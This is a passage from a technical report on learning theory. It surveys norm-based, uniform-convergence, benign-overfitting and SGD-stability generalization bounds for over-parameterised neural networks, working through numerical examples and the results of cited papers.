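The bound can still be large for small networks. Suppose a network has the layer sizes of the running example and fresh random weights with the usual variance, 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The spectral norms are about 5.9, 2.8 and 1.4, and their product is 24. With zero as the reference, the square bracket contributes a factor of about 110. For a margin of 1, the term ρ·S/(γ√n) is about 33, before constants and logarithms.

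### Removing the explicit dependence on depth

The square bracket is at least L^(3/2), so the bound becomes trivial for deep networks even if the product of the norms stays constant. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduce this factor by using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the layers have Frobenius norms of at most F₁, …, F_L and the network has a single output and no biases, then

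Rad(H) ≤ ρ·F₁·…·F_L·(√(2L·ln 2) + 1)/√n.

Earlier proofs peeled off one layer at a time and paid a factor of 2 for each ReLU, or 2^L in total. The new proof bounds the logarithm of an average exponential instead:

n·Rad(H) ≤ (1/λ)·ln E[exp(λ·sup Σ sᵢh(xᵢ))].

The factors of 2 now collect inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L·ln 2. Choosing the best λ reduces this to order √L.

In the running example, fresh random weights have Frobenius norms of about 14, 14 and 1.4. With these norms as the limits, the complexity is at most 11 and the bound on the gap is about 44, much worse than the 2.71 from the covering argument. But if the product of the three norms is at most 0.53 instead of 283, the gap is at most 0.1, however wide the hidden layers are. This is the first bound in the report that can be informative for an over-parameterised network, if the network's weights are small enough.

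A second result by Golowich and colleagues removes the dependence on depth as well. If the product of the Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, a deep network must contain a layer that is nearly rank one, which passes on little more than a single number. The layers after it then compute nearly a function of one variable, which is easy to learn however many layers there are. However, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so, ignoring logarithms, it improves on the √L bound only when L exceeds √n, or about 245 layers for 60,000 examples.

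### How the product of norms grows

The term "size-independent" applies only if the product of the norms does not grow with depth. The table gives the product when every layer has the same norm.

| Norm of each layer | 3 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 58 | 3,300 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |

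Because the bounds fall like 1/√n, offsetting a product of 1,000 takes a million times as many examples. The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a 100 × 100 matrix that preserves the length of every vector has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, for this reason, layers of rank r with a spectral norm of 1 can require on the order of r^L examples.

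A proof that uses only the norms of the weights cannot remove their product from the bound. Golowich and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity can be as large as the product of the norms times ρ/(γ√n), with an extra factor of √w if only the spectral norms are limited. But Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that such lower bounds mostly reflect the size of the network's outputs. The lower bounds they discuss do not settle what happens when the loss is bounded or the spectral norms stay near 1.

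### Measured values

Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare networks rather than to certify an error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels and again with random labels. The product of spectral norms was larger for the random labels and tracked the generalization gap closely, although it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins also ranked datasets in a plausible order of difficulty, with MNIST far easier than CIFAR-10.

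The bounds' numerical values are much less useful. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a bound based on the path-norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. The path-norm never exceeds the corresponding product of layer norms. For ResNet18, a standard network trained on 1.27 million ImageNet images, the bound would be informative if the path-norm were about 10 or less, but the measured value was 1.3 × 10³⁰. For four deeper ResNets, the path-norm was too large to store as a 32-bit number.

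Pruning ResNet18's smallest weights over 19 rounds, with retraining, lowered its path-norm to about 10¹⁷. The pruned network was more accurate on test data than the original for the first 11 rounds, so a large part of the path-norm is unrelated to accuracy.

Training can also constrain the weight norms directly. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the norms throughout training, then multiplied and added them to get an upper limit on the network's sensitivity to its input. For small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, they lowered this limit from 7,619 to 15 at the same accuracy of 45%. A transformer with 145 million parameters predicted only 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly with a limit below 10, and needed a limit of 10²⁶⁴ to match the 39% of an unconstrained model. However, on one batch of text, no activation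 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ limit exceeded 160, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous. It reports that some correlate negatively with generalization and that others cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) found bounds that grow with the number of training examples.

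### Sparse and low-rank weights

Spectral-norm bounds are loose partly because of avoidable steps in their proofs. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound with log(1 + x) terms and shows that replacing them with x leads to a spectral-norm bound. In one example, the new bound shrinks like √t·e^(−2t) as a parameter t grows, while the spectral-norm bound shrinks only like e^(−t).

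Nong and Ledent weaken the influence of the product itself. They split each weight matrix into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, which they control by their norm. An exponent p between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and one can choose it after training, separately for each layer. With p = 1 throughout, the product of spectral norms enters only as its cube root, so a product of a million contributes a factor of 100, though the width adds a factor of its own. As p approaches 0 the product disappears, and the bound is of order

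√(L·(number of nonzero weights)/n).

If pruning left the running example with a tenth of its parameters, this would be 0.24, ignoring constants and logarithms. In tests on CIFAR-10 with eight-layer networks, the bound was much tighter than one based on all parameters. Nong and Ledent still describe their bounds as vacuous for large, deep networks.

In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use offset Rademacher complexity to bound the excess risk of transformers, improving the rate from order 1/√n to order 1/n.

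*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) addresses the dependence on depth. Earlier bounds for transformers with L blocks contain a factor C^L, where C depends on the norms in each block. With C = 2 and 24 blocks, this factor is about 17 million. Sakai and Imaizumi split each matrix by its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in its principal directions, and count only the large ones. If every matrix has rank at most r, the factor C^L drops out of the bound, which is then of order √(rLw/n), where w is the width of the model and n is the number of training examples.

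For 12 blocks, a width of 768 and a rank of 64, rLw is about 590,000, so the bound requires at least that many examples, times constants and logarithms. At full rank it requires about 7 million, a third of the number of weights in the simplified transformer that the theorem covers. Without low rank, removing the product of norms makes the required number of examples grow with the number of parameters again.

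On trained BERT language models of different sizes, the main factor of the new bound grew more slowly with depth and width than that of an earlier norm-based bound. Using the rank alone worked best in every case, partly because BERT's design limits the rank of its attention matrices to 64. Sakai and Imaizumi compared only these growth rates, and expect the bounds to be vacuous at this scale.

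## Why worst-case bounds fail for over-parameterised networks

Uniform bounds based on covering numbers, the VC dimension or weight norms are almost always vacuous for over-parameterised networks. Sharper constants would not fix this, because the worst-case gap between training and test error can be close to its maximum even when the trained network's own gap is small.

### Networks that fit random labels

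In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with random ones, using the same networks and SGD settings. The table shows their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All four networks also fitted the correct labels perfectly.

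| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, correct labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

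The small Inception network has a generalization gap of 14 points with correct labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the inputs is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points. A family of networks that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of 1, which makes the bound on the error rate higher than 100%. The VC dimension gives no useful bound for such a family either.

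The worst-case gap really is that large, and the fault does not lie only in the proofs. Zhang and colleagues construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters that can produce any labels on n given inputs of dimension d. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in total, each made up of 3,072 numbers, so 123,072 parameters are enough. Some setting of those parameters is right on all 50,000 training images and wrong on all 10,000 test images. (The running example has 60,000 training examples and ten inputs, for which the construction needs 120,010 parameters, about ten times as many as the network has.)

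Regularization does not shrink the family enough to change this conclusion. With weight decay on, the small Inception network could still fit the random labels. Turning off both weight decay and random cropping lowered its test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

The experiments do not rule out a uniform bound that works for a smaller family of networks, those that SGD finds when the labels are correct. Norm-based bounds are meant to isolate such a family by measuring the trained weights.

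### Bounds that grow with the data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested how norm-based bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST with a batch size of 1, and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. The fixed margin makes runs with different amounts of data comparable.

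As the training set size n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43). But the distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. The factor 1/√n in the bounds could not offset this growth. The spectrally normalised bound and a closely related bound both grew like n^0.68, so with ten times as much data the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8.

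The bounds improved with larger batches, so the exact rate is specific to this set-up. Still, a bound that grows with more data cannot explain why the error falls. The growth is not due to the number of parameters, which stayed the same throughout.

### A linear classifier for which every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no choice of norm can help. Their example is a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1. Each input has a signal part, which is 2/√n times the label, and a noise part with M coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/M. The squared length of the noise part is therefore about 32.

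Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y times the classifier's output. The signal weight ends at 2√n, and the noise weights end as the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label. Suppose M is 1,024 times n, or about 61 million for 60,000 examples. The classifier's output then has the following values.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Result |
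|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4y | random, standard deviation 1 | wrong about once in 30,000 |
| Training example | 4y | about 32y | right |
| Training example with its noise part negated | 4y | about −32y | wrong |

The noise contributes heavily to the classifier's output on the training examples because the weights contain each example's own noise. Negating the noise in every training example, while keeping the signal and the labels, gives a mirrored training set in which the classifier misclassifies every example. The proof uses the fact that this mirrored set is exactly as likely as the original, since the noise is normally distributed and symmetric around zero.

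1. Suppose that a uniform bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/4. It then holds on some collection of training sets that has at least this probability. Discard every classifier except those that SGD returns on training sets in the collection. No uniform bound that covers SGD's output can use a smaller family.
2. A random training set belongs to the collection with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does its mirrored version. Both belong to it with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half.
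3. With probability close to 1, the classifier trained on a random training set has a tiny risk and gets the whole mirrored set wrong. Some training set therefore has all of these properties at once.
4. The classifier trained on that set is in the family, and the mirrored set is in the collection. On the mirrored set, the classifier has an empirical risk of 1 and a risk near 0, so the uniform bound must be close to 1.

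The bound is nearly vacuous even though every classifier in the family can have a tiny risk. Each classifier fails on only a few unlikely training sets, but these sets differ between classifiers, and a uniform bound can exclude only one collection of training sets for the whole family.

A norm-based bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training examples have margin about 36. The Rademacher bound for linear predictors then limits the gap to 1.9, however large n is.

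Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell like 1/√n. But when they moved every training point onto the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified the whole new set, even with about 60,000 points. They conjecture that SGD often finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny distortions around the training points. The evidence for the ReLU network is experimental, since they had no formula for the trained weights.

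The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. In the linear example, the empirical risk on the mirrored set is far above the risk, which is harmless. A one-sided bound on risk minus empirical risk could be tiny, because no classifier in the family has a large risk. But using this fact would require already knowing the risk, and common proof techniques give two-sided bounds. The theorem also doesn't rule out uniform bounds for training with explicit regularization.

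Many researchers have taken Nagarajan and Kolter's result as evidence against uniform convergence (the usual name for the uniform approach) in general. For example, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) write in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that uniform convergence has proved inadequate for deep learning. The replies to Nagarajan and Kolter suggest a narrower conclusion. These replies mostly concern linear regression, where one can compute the risk of a predictor that fits noisy data and check the bounds against it.

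### Benign overfitting

Suppose that labels equal v\*·x plus noise of variance σ², and each input x has more coordinates than there are training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. The shortest is v̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the vector of labels. Gradient descent started from zero converges to this solution.

No predictor can have a risk below σ², and v̂ has an empirical risk of 0, so the gap between its risk and its empirical risk is at least σ² however much data there is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that this holds for any predictor that fits noisy data exactly. A bound on the gap therefore cannot shrink to zero. It is more useful to ask whether the risk of v̂ approaches σ², in which case the overfitting is benign.

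Suppose there are n = 60,000 examples, with ten useful coordinates of variance 1 and M = 6,000,000 irrelevant ones of variance 0.0001, and that v\* has length 1 and σ² = 0.1. The shortest solution, v̂, fits the noise in the labels mainly by giving tiny weights to the irrelevant coordinates. On a new input their contributions mostly cancel, adding about σ²·n/(M − n) to the risk, which is 1% of σ². The irrelevant coordinates also act together like a penalty on large weights, shrinking the useful weights by about 1%. The risk is about 0.101, barely above the minimum of 0.1, although v̂ reproduces every noisy label.

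With only 120,000 irrelevant coordinates, n/(M − n) is 1, and fitting the noise doubles the risk. More parameters therefore help here, but only because there are many extra coordinates and each one is weak.

The general conditions come from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). In a slightly more general form by Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, they require a cut-off k, which may change with n, between strong and weak directions of the inputs. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along these directions in decreasing order, let T be the sum of λᵢ over i > k, and let M_eff be T² divided by the sum of λᵢ² over i > k. As n grows, three ratios must go to zero:

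k/n, ‖v\*‖²·T/n and n/M_eff.

M_eff is the number of weak directions, with low-variance directions given less weight. In the example with six million irrelevant coordinates, k is 10, T is 600 and M_eff is six million, so the ratios are 0.0002, 0.01 and 0.01.

These results concern regression with a correct linear model. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the average label is not a linear function of the inputs, the shortest solution generally does not approach the best linear predictor, even when the inputs meet the usual conditions. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed outside linear regression, even for linear classification.

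### Uniform bounds that survive

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) first confirms that the ordinary approach fails in the same regression problem. If a family contains v̂ with probability above 2/3, its expected worst-case gap does not settle at or below 1.5σ², so a uniform bound cannot show that the risk approaches σ².

They then replace v̂ with a nearby predictor g, the shortest solution that fits the training data after someone removes the noise from the labels. The expected gap of v̂ splits exactly into three parts:

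E[R(v̂) − R̂(v̂)] = E[R(v̂) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R̂(g)] + E[R̂(g) − R̂(v̂)].

The middle term is the gap of g. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, g lies in a family whose worst-case gap goes to zero, so a uniform bound controls this term. The last term is the average squared noise in the training labels, which is close to σ². The first term is the extra risk from fitting the noise, and it needs a direct calculation like the one above.

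Negrea and colleagues apply the same idea to a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, where they get g by retraining on partly re-randomised data. For the linear classifier above, an obvious nearby predictor is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This predictor has few parameters and a small uniform bound, but by Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem no two-sided uniform bound can also cover the original classifier, so it takes a separate argument to show that the two have similar risks. The method is useful for proofs but does not provide certificates, because finding g in the regression problem requires knowing the noise.

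Koehler and colleagues keep the original predictor and change the family instead. They consider only weight vectors that fit the training data exactly. This would exclude the troublesome pairs in the linear classifier, because a classifier that gets the whole mirrored set wrong does not fit it. For regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that with high probability every v of length at most c that fits the data exactly satisfies

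R(v) ≤ (1 + γ)·c²·E‖x‖²/n,

where γ goes to zero as n grows. The length of v̂ is at most about ‖v\*‖ + σ√(n/T). Using this as c, and a refined version of the bound in which T replaces E‖x‖², gives

R(v̂) ≤ (1 + small terms)·(σ + ‖v\*‖·√(T/n))².

If T/n goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches σ², so a norm-based uniform bound does explain benign overfitting here. The leading factor has to approach 1, because a bound twice as large would approach 2σ² and could not show that the overfitting is harmless. Older bounds for predictors that fit the data exactly had larger leading factors.

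In the example with six million irrelevant coordinates, the squared bracket is 0.17, while the actual risk is about 0.10. The terms that should be small are not yet small at n = 60,000, because the proof allows a constant of up to 66 in γ. Koehler and colleagues suspect that similar bounds hold much more broadly, but their proof covers only linear predictors with Gaussian inputs.

### Why no bound can be tight in every case

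Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for over-parameterised families, no single formula based on the trained network and its training set can accurately estimate the risk across all data distributions and training algorithms. The results above do not rule out such a formula.

Suppose the family shatters V inputs, all equally likely and labelled by coin flips, and the training set has n ≤ V/2 examples. One learner always returns the same network, which by luck labels every input correctly, so its risk is 0. Another learner returns a random network among those that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its risk is at least about (V − n)/(2V).

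Given the training set, the true labelling is itself a random one among those that fit, so no formula can distinguish the two learners' networks. For at least one of the learners, any formula's estimate therefore differs from the true risk by at least (V − n)/(4V) in about half of the draws. This difference is at least 1/8 for n up to V/2, and about 0.24 for a VC dimension of 1.6 million and 50,000 examples. A constant estimate of 25% would be about as accurate.

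Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which check whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so when the true function is a parity, a learner that returns a parity has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer examples than input bits, more than one parity fits the data. A learner biased towards some parities has a risk of 0 when the true function is one of them. When it isn't, one of them often still fits the training set, and the learner returns it with a risk of 1/2. The training set doesn't distinguish these two cases. For some parity, any estimate of the risk is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14%.

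In a version with 11 labels, the estimate has a more than 40% chance of being off by about 0.45 or more. Guessing at random between the two possible risks would be wrong half the time. The trade-off applies to at least some neural networks, because certain architectures provably learn a suitable set of parities with SGD.

Both theorems require a bound to be tight for every distribution that some predictor in the family labels perfectly. They define a setting as over-parameterised if no algorithm can learn all of these distributions from n examples, which differs from having more parameters than examples. They do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network. A bound that is small for ordinary photographs and large for random labels would fail this requirement because of cases that hardly matter in practice, such as a learner that happens to return the right answer.

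Tight bounds therefore remain possible for specified kinds of data, or for algorithms that provably cannot learn the sets that the trade-off requires. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every new bound for over-parameterised networks include an assumption of one of these types. They acknowledge that other researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, since one can check how tight a bound is for each trained network. One can also still measure the error on held-out data, because the theorems cover only formulas that use the training set.

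### Comparing measures across trained networks

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. To rank networks, researchers drop the constants and use the main term of a bound, such as a product of norms, as a measure of how well a network should generalize. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than a dozen bounds this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). None was tight throughout, and according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), networks with better scores on many of the measures tended to generalize worse.

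Such comparisons often check only whether changing the training settings moves the measure and the test error in the same direction. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues ran a second large comparison in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the two comparisons that no single measure explains generalization under every kind of change.

Zhang and Louis then examined the measures' size and trend as well as their direction. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and changed one setting at a time. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path-norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell as the sets grew. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to about 0.1, with no steady trend. Reducing Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the starting value to between 100,000 and a million, and the path-norm then fell by four orders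 of magnitude as the training set grew. Test error barely differed across the three set-ups.

Some of this sensitivity is unrelated to the function the network computes. Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights. For such networks, Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights, and therefore a measure based on their size, grow without limit under one of them.

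A measure can be insensitive to settings and still fail to distinguish between datasets. One of the better-regarded measures gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed greatly and fell at different rates. The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's tests was based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. It ranked the three datasets correctly and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. But it does not depend on the optimiser, and they computed it with an approximation for very wide networks that leaves out how a network's internal features change in training. It can therefore explain why some datasets are harder than others, but not why one training method works better than another.

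### Whether older theory already explains this

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that these phenomena never required a new theory of generalization. In his view, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalise the size of the whole family. Other bounds, some of them decades old, assign each predictor a weight before training and guarantee a smaller gap between training and test error for predictors with a larger weight. This gap can be small even for a huge family if the trained network is one of the predictors given a large weight, such as those with a short description. One such bound guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

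These bounds also distinguish correct labels from random ones, a requirement for useful measures that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proposed in a later version of their paper. Wilson cites bounds for networks trained on MNIST that were informative with correct labels and vacuous with random ones.

Wilson supports the argument with simple models that behave like large networks. One is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of

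Σⱼ γʲ·wⱼ²

on its coefficients wⱼ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of x¹⁰ costs 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. The polynomial fits simple data with its cheap low-order terms, but it can still use the expensive ones to fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for regression, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fits all the training labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the share of random labels grows.

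Wilson makes the same case for double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. The pattern also appears in linear models, and researchers described it as early as 1989. He attributes the second fall to the growing number of ways to fit the data exactly, with simpler solutions taking up a growing share of the parameter space. He adds that SGD may not be essential, since drawing random parameters until some fit the data has given competitive results.

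Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account relies on a different kind of simplicity from that of the classical theory. A small VC dimension guarantees a small gap for any distribution. A short description of a single predictor has no such general connection to a small risk, because its length depends on the chosen language. The family of functions sin(αx) has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that description-length bounds can be informative, but only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the language fixed beforehand. This compressibility is an assumption about the data that still needs explaining.

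The certificates, including the 16.6% limit, hold despite this objection because their validity doesn't depend on knowing why the network compresses well. Wilson offers evidence that both real data and trained networks tend towards short descriptions, but the evidence is empirical, and he calls it an open question why this tendency seems to be stronger in larger networks.

Zhang and Louis raise a more practical problem with the tightest of these bounds. Computing the bound requires compressing the network, which raises its training error. In their tests, this error was large and grew with the size of the training set until it was close to the compressed network's test error. The description-length term hardly changed with the amount of data on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound was therefore tight mainly because the compressed network's training error was close to its test error, which does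 little to explain why the original network, with almost no training error, also does well on new data.

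## Bounds from the behaviour of SGD

Stability bounds and information-theoretic bounds start from the training procedure, so they can use properties specific to SGD, which uniform bounds cannot. Stability bounds depend on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes, and information-theoretic bounds depend on how much information the final parameters contain about the training set. Neither quantity has to grow with the number of parameters.

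### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Let A(S) be the predictor that an algorithm A returns for the training set S. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for every possible example z,

|E[ℓ(A(S), z)] − E[ℓ(A(S′), z)]| ≤ γ.

The expectation E is over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which SGD draws its examples. An algorithm that ignores the data has γ = 0, while one that memorises the training labels and gives the wrong label everywhere else has γ = 1, because replacing one example changes the loss at that example's input from 0 to 1.

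Stability bounds the average generalization gap. Draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one further example z′, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′. The expected risk of A(S) is its expected loss on z′. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them changes no expectation, so the expected loss of A(S) on zᵢ equals the expected loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on z′. Averaging over i gives

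E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n)·Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

The two training sets in each term differ in one example, so no term exceeds γ in absolute value, and neither does the average gap.

### Two runs of SGD that differ in one example

To bound γ for SGD, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two runs on training sets that differ at one position. Both runs start from the same parameters and draw the same positions in the same order, one example per step. Suppose the gradient of the loss never has length greater than Λ. If the final parameters are a distance Δ apart, the two losses on any example differ by at most ΛΔ, so a bound on the average of Δ gives a bound on γ.

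At each step, the runs have a 1/n chance of drawing the position where the training sets differ. If they do, each run moves by at most ηₜΛ, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηₜΛ. Otherwise, both runs take a gradient step on the same example, and the change in distance depends on the shape of the loss.

Suppose the loss is a convex function of the parameters and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Let u be the difference between the two parameter vectors, and g and g′ the two gradients. The squared distance after a shared step is

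‖u‖² − 2η·(g − g′)·u + η²‖g − g′‖².

For a convex, β-smooth function, (g − g′)·u is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β. The distance therefore cannot grow as long as η is at most 2/β. Only the changed example pushes the runs apart, by at most 2ηₜΛ/n per step on average, so

γ ≤ (2Λ²/n)·(η₁ + … + η_T).

With a constant step size η, each pass through the data adds 2Λ²η to the bound. For Λ = 1 and η = 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten, regardless of the number of parameters. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, as a convex loss with weight decay does, then steps on shared examples bring the runs closer together, provided the steps are small enough. The bound is then 2Λ²/(μn), however long training lasts. With Λ = 1, μ = 0.01 and 60,000 examples, the bound is 0.0033.

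Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that for several standard convex problems even the best uniform bound is larger by a factor of order √D. For 11,301 parameters, √D is about 106.

A small γ is not enough for a low risk, since SGD with tiny steps is very stable but hardly learns. Hardt and colleagues therefore add a classical bound on the optimisation error, which falls as the steps add up, and choose the step size that minimises the total. If the start lies within r of a minimiser of the empirical risk, the average of the T iterates has an expected risk of at most

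E[min R̂] + (rΛ/√n)·√(2 + n/T).

The expected minimum of the empirical risk is never above the lowest possible risk, so the excess risk is at most √3·rΛ/√n after one pass, and this bound approaches √2·rΛ/√n as the number of passes grows. The older analysis of SGD gave a bound of rΛ/√n but was valid only for a single pass.

### Why non-convexity forces steps of order 1/t

A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so two runs of SGD can move apart even when they use the same examples. Near a maximum where the loss is −βθ²/2, a gradient step with step size η multiplies θ by 1 + ηβ, so the distance between two runs on opposite sides of the maximum grows by that factor at every step. For a β-smooth loss, this is the largest factor by which a step on the same example can increase the distance. Over all of training, the factors multiply to at most exp(β·Σηₜ).

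With β = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, a single pass over 60,000 examples allows a factor of e^600. Ma and colleagues explain why the usual remedy is a step size of order 1/t. For the factor to grow only like a power of T, the sum of the step sizes must grow no faster than ln T. Steps of c/t meet this condition and give a factor of about T^(βc).

The proof also uses a delay. The two runs are identical until they first draw the changed example, and the chance of this happening in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If it happens later, the steps have already become small. For losses between 0 and 1, Hardt and colleagues obtain

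γ ≤ t₀/n + (2Λ²/(β(n−1)))·(T/t₀)^(βc),

and a nearly optimal t₀ turns this into

γ ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n−1)) · (2cΛ²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

For n = 60,000 and Λ = c = 1, the bound depends strongly on the smoothness β. With β = 1 it is 0.012 after one pass and 0.037 after ten. With β = 10 it is 0.43 after one pass and a vacuous 3.5 after ten. Full gradient descent uses the changed example at every step, so the example affects training without delay. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for it on non-convex losses.

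Step sizes of c/t make training slow. In the running example, the step sizes in the first pass add up to about 11.6c, and the next nine passes together add only 2.3c. The smoothness assumption also fails for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. The exponential factor may be very pessimistic, since the distance between the paired networks that Hardt and colleagues trained with constant step sizes grew more slowly than linearly.

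Several common techniques improve the bound. Weight decay with coefficient μ replaces β with β − μ, clipping the gradients limits Λ, and dropout shortens the gradient steps. Hardt and colleagues left open the effect of momentum, which they thought might speed up training but harm generalization. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) reviews earlier stability bounds for momentum, which covered quadratic and strongly convex losses.

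A more basic difficulty is that uniform stability must hold for every pair of training sets, whatever the distribution. Zhao warns that this can be too strong a requirement for large non-convex models. In the experiment with random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points, so its training procedure must have a γ of at least about 0.9 for the 0–1 loss. The same γ applies to the correct labels, for which the gap was only 14 points. Uniform stability therefore cannot give a useful bound for any procedure that fits random labels. Training with steps of order 1/t avoids this problem only if it learns too slowly to fit random labels.

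### Larger steps for homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues allow larger steps by using a symmetry of many networks. A network Φ is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network with H layers and no biases is H-homogeneous. Layers that normalise their weights do not count towards H, so a deep network can be 3-homogeneous if only its last three layers are unnormalised.

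With labels of +1 and −1, the sign of the output determines the predicted class, so only the direction v = θ/‖θ‖ of the weights matters. Ma and colleagues use the loss max(0, −y·Φ(x)), which is also H-homogeneous. Its gradient at θ is ‖θ‖^(H−1) times its gradient at v. Dividing the SGD update by ‖θ‖ shows that a step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of size

η·‖θ‖^(H−2)

would on the unit sphere. For H = 3, this effective step size is η·‖θ‖.

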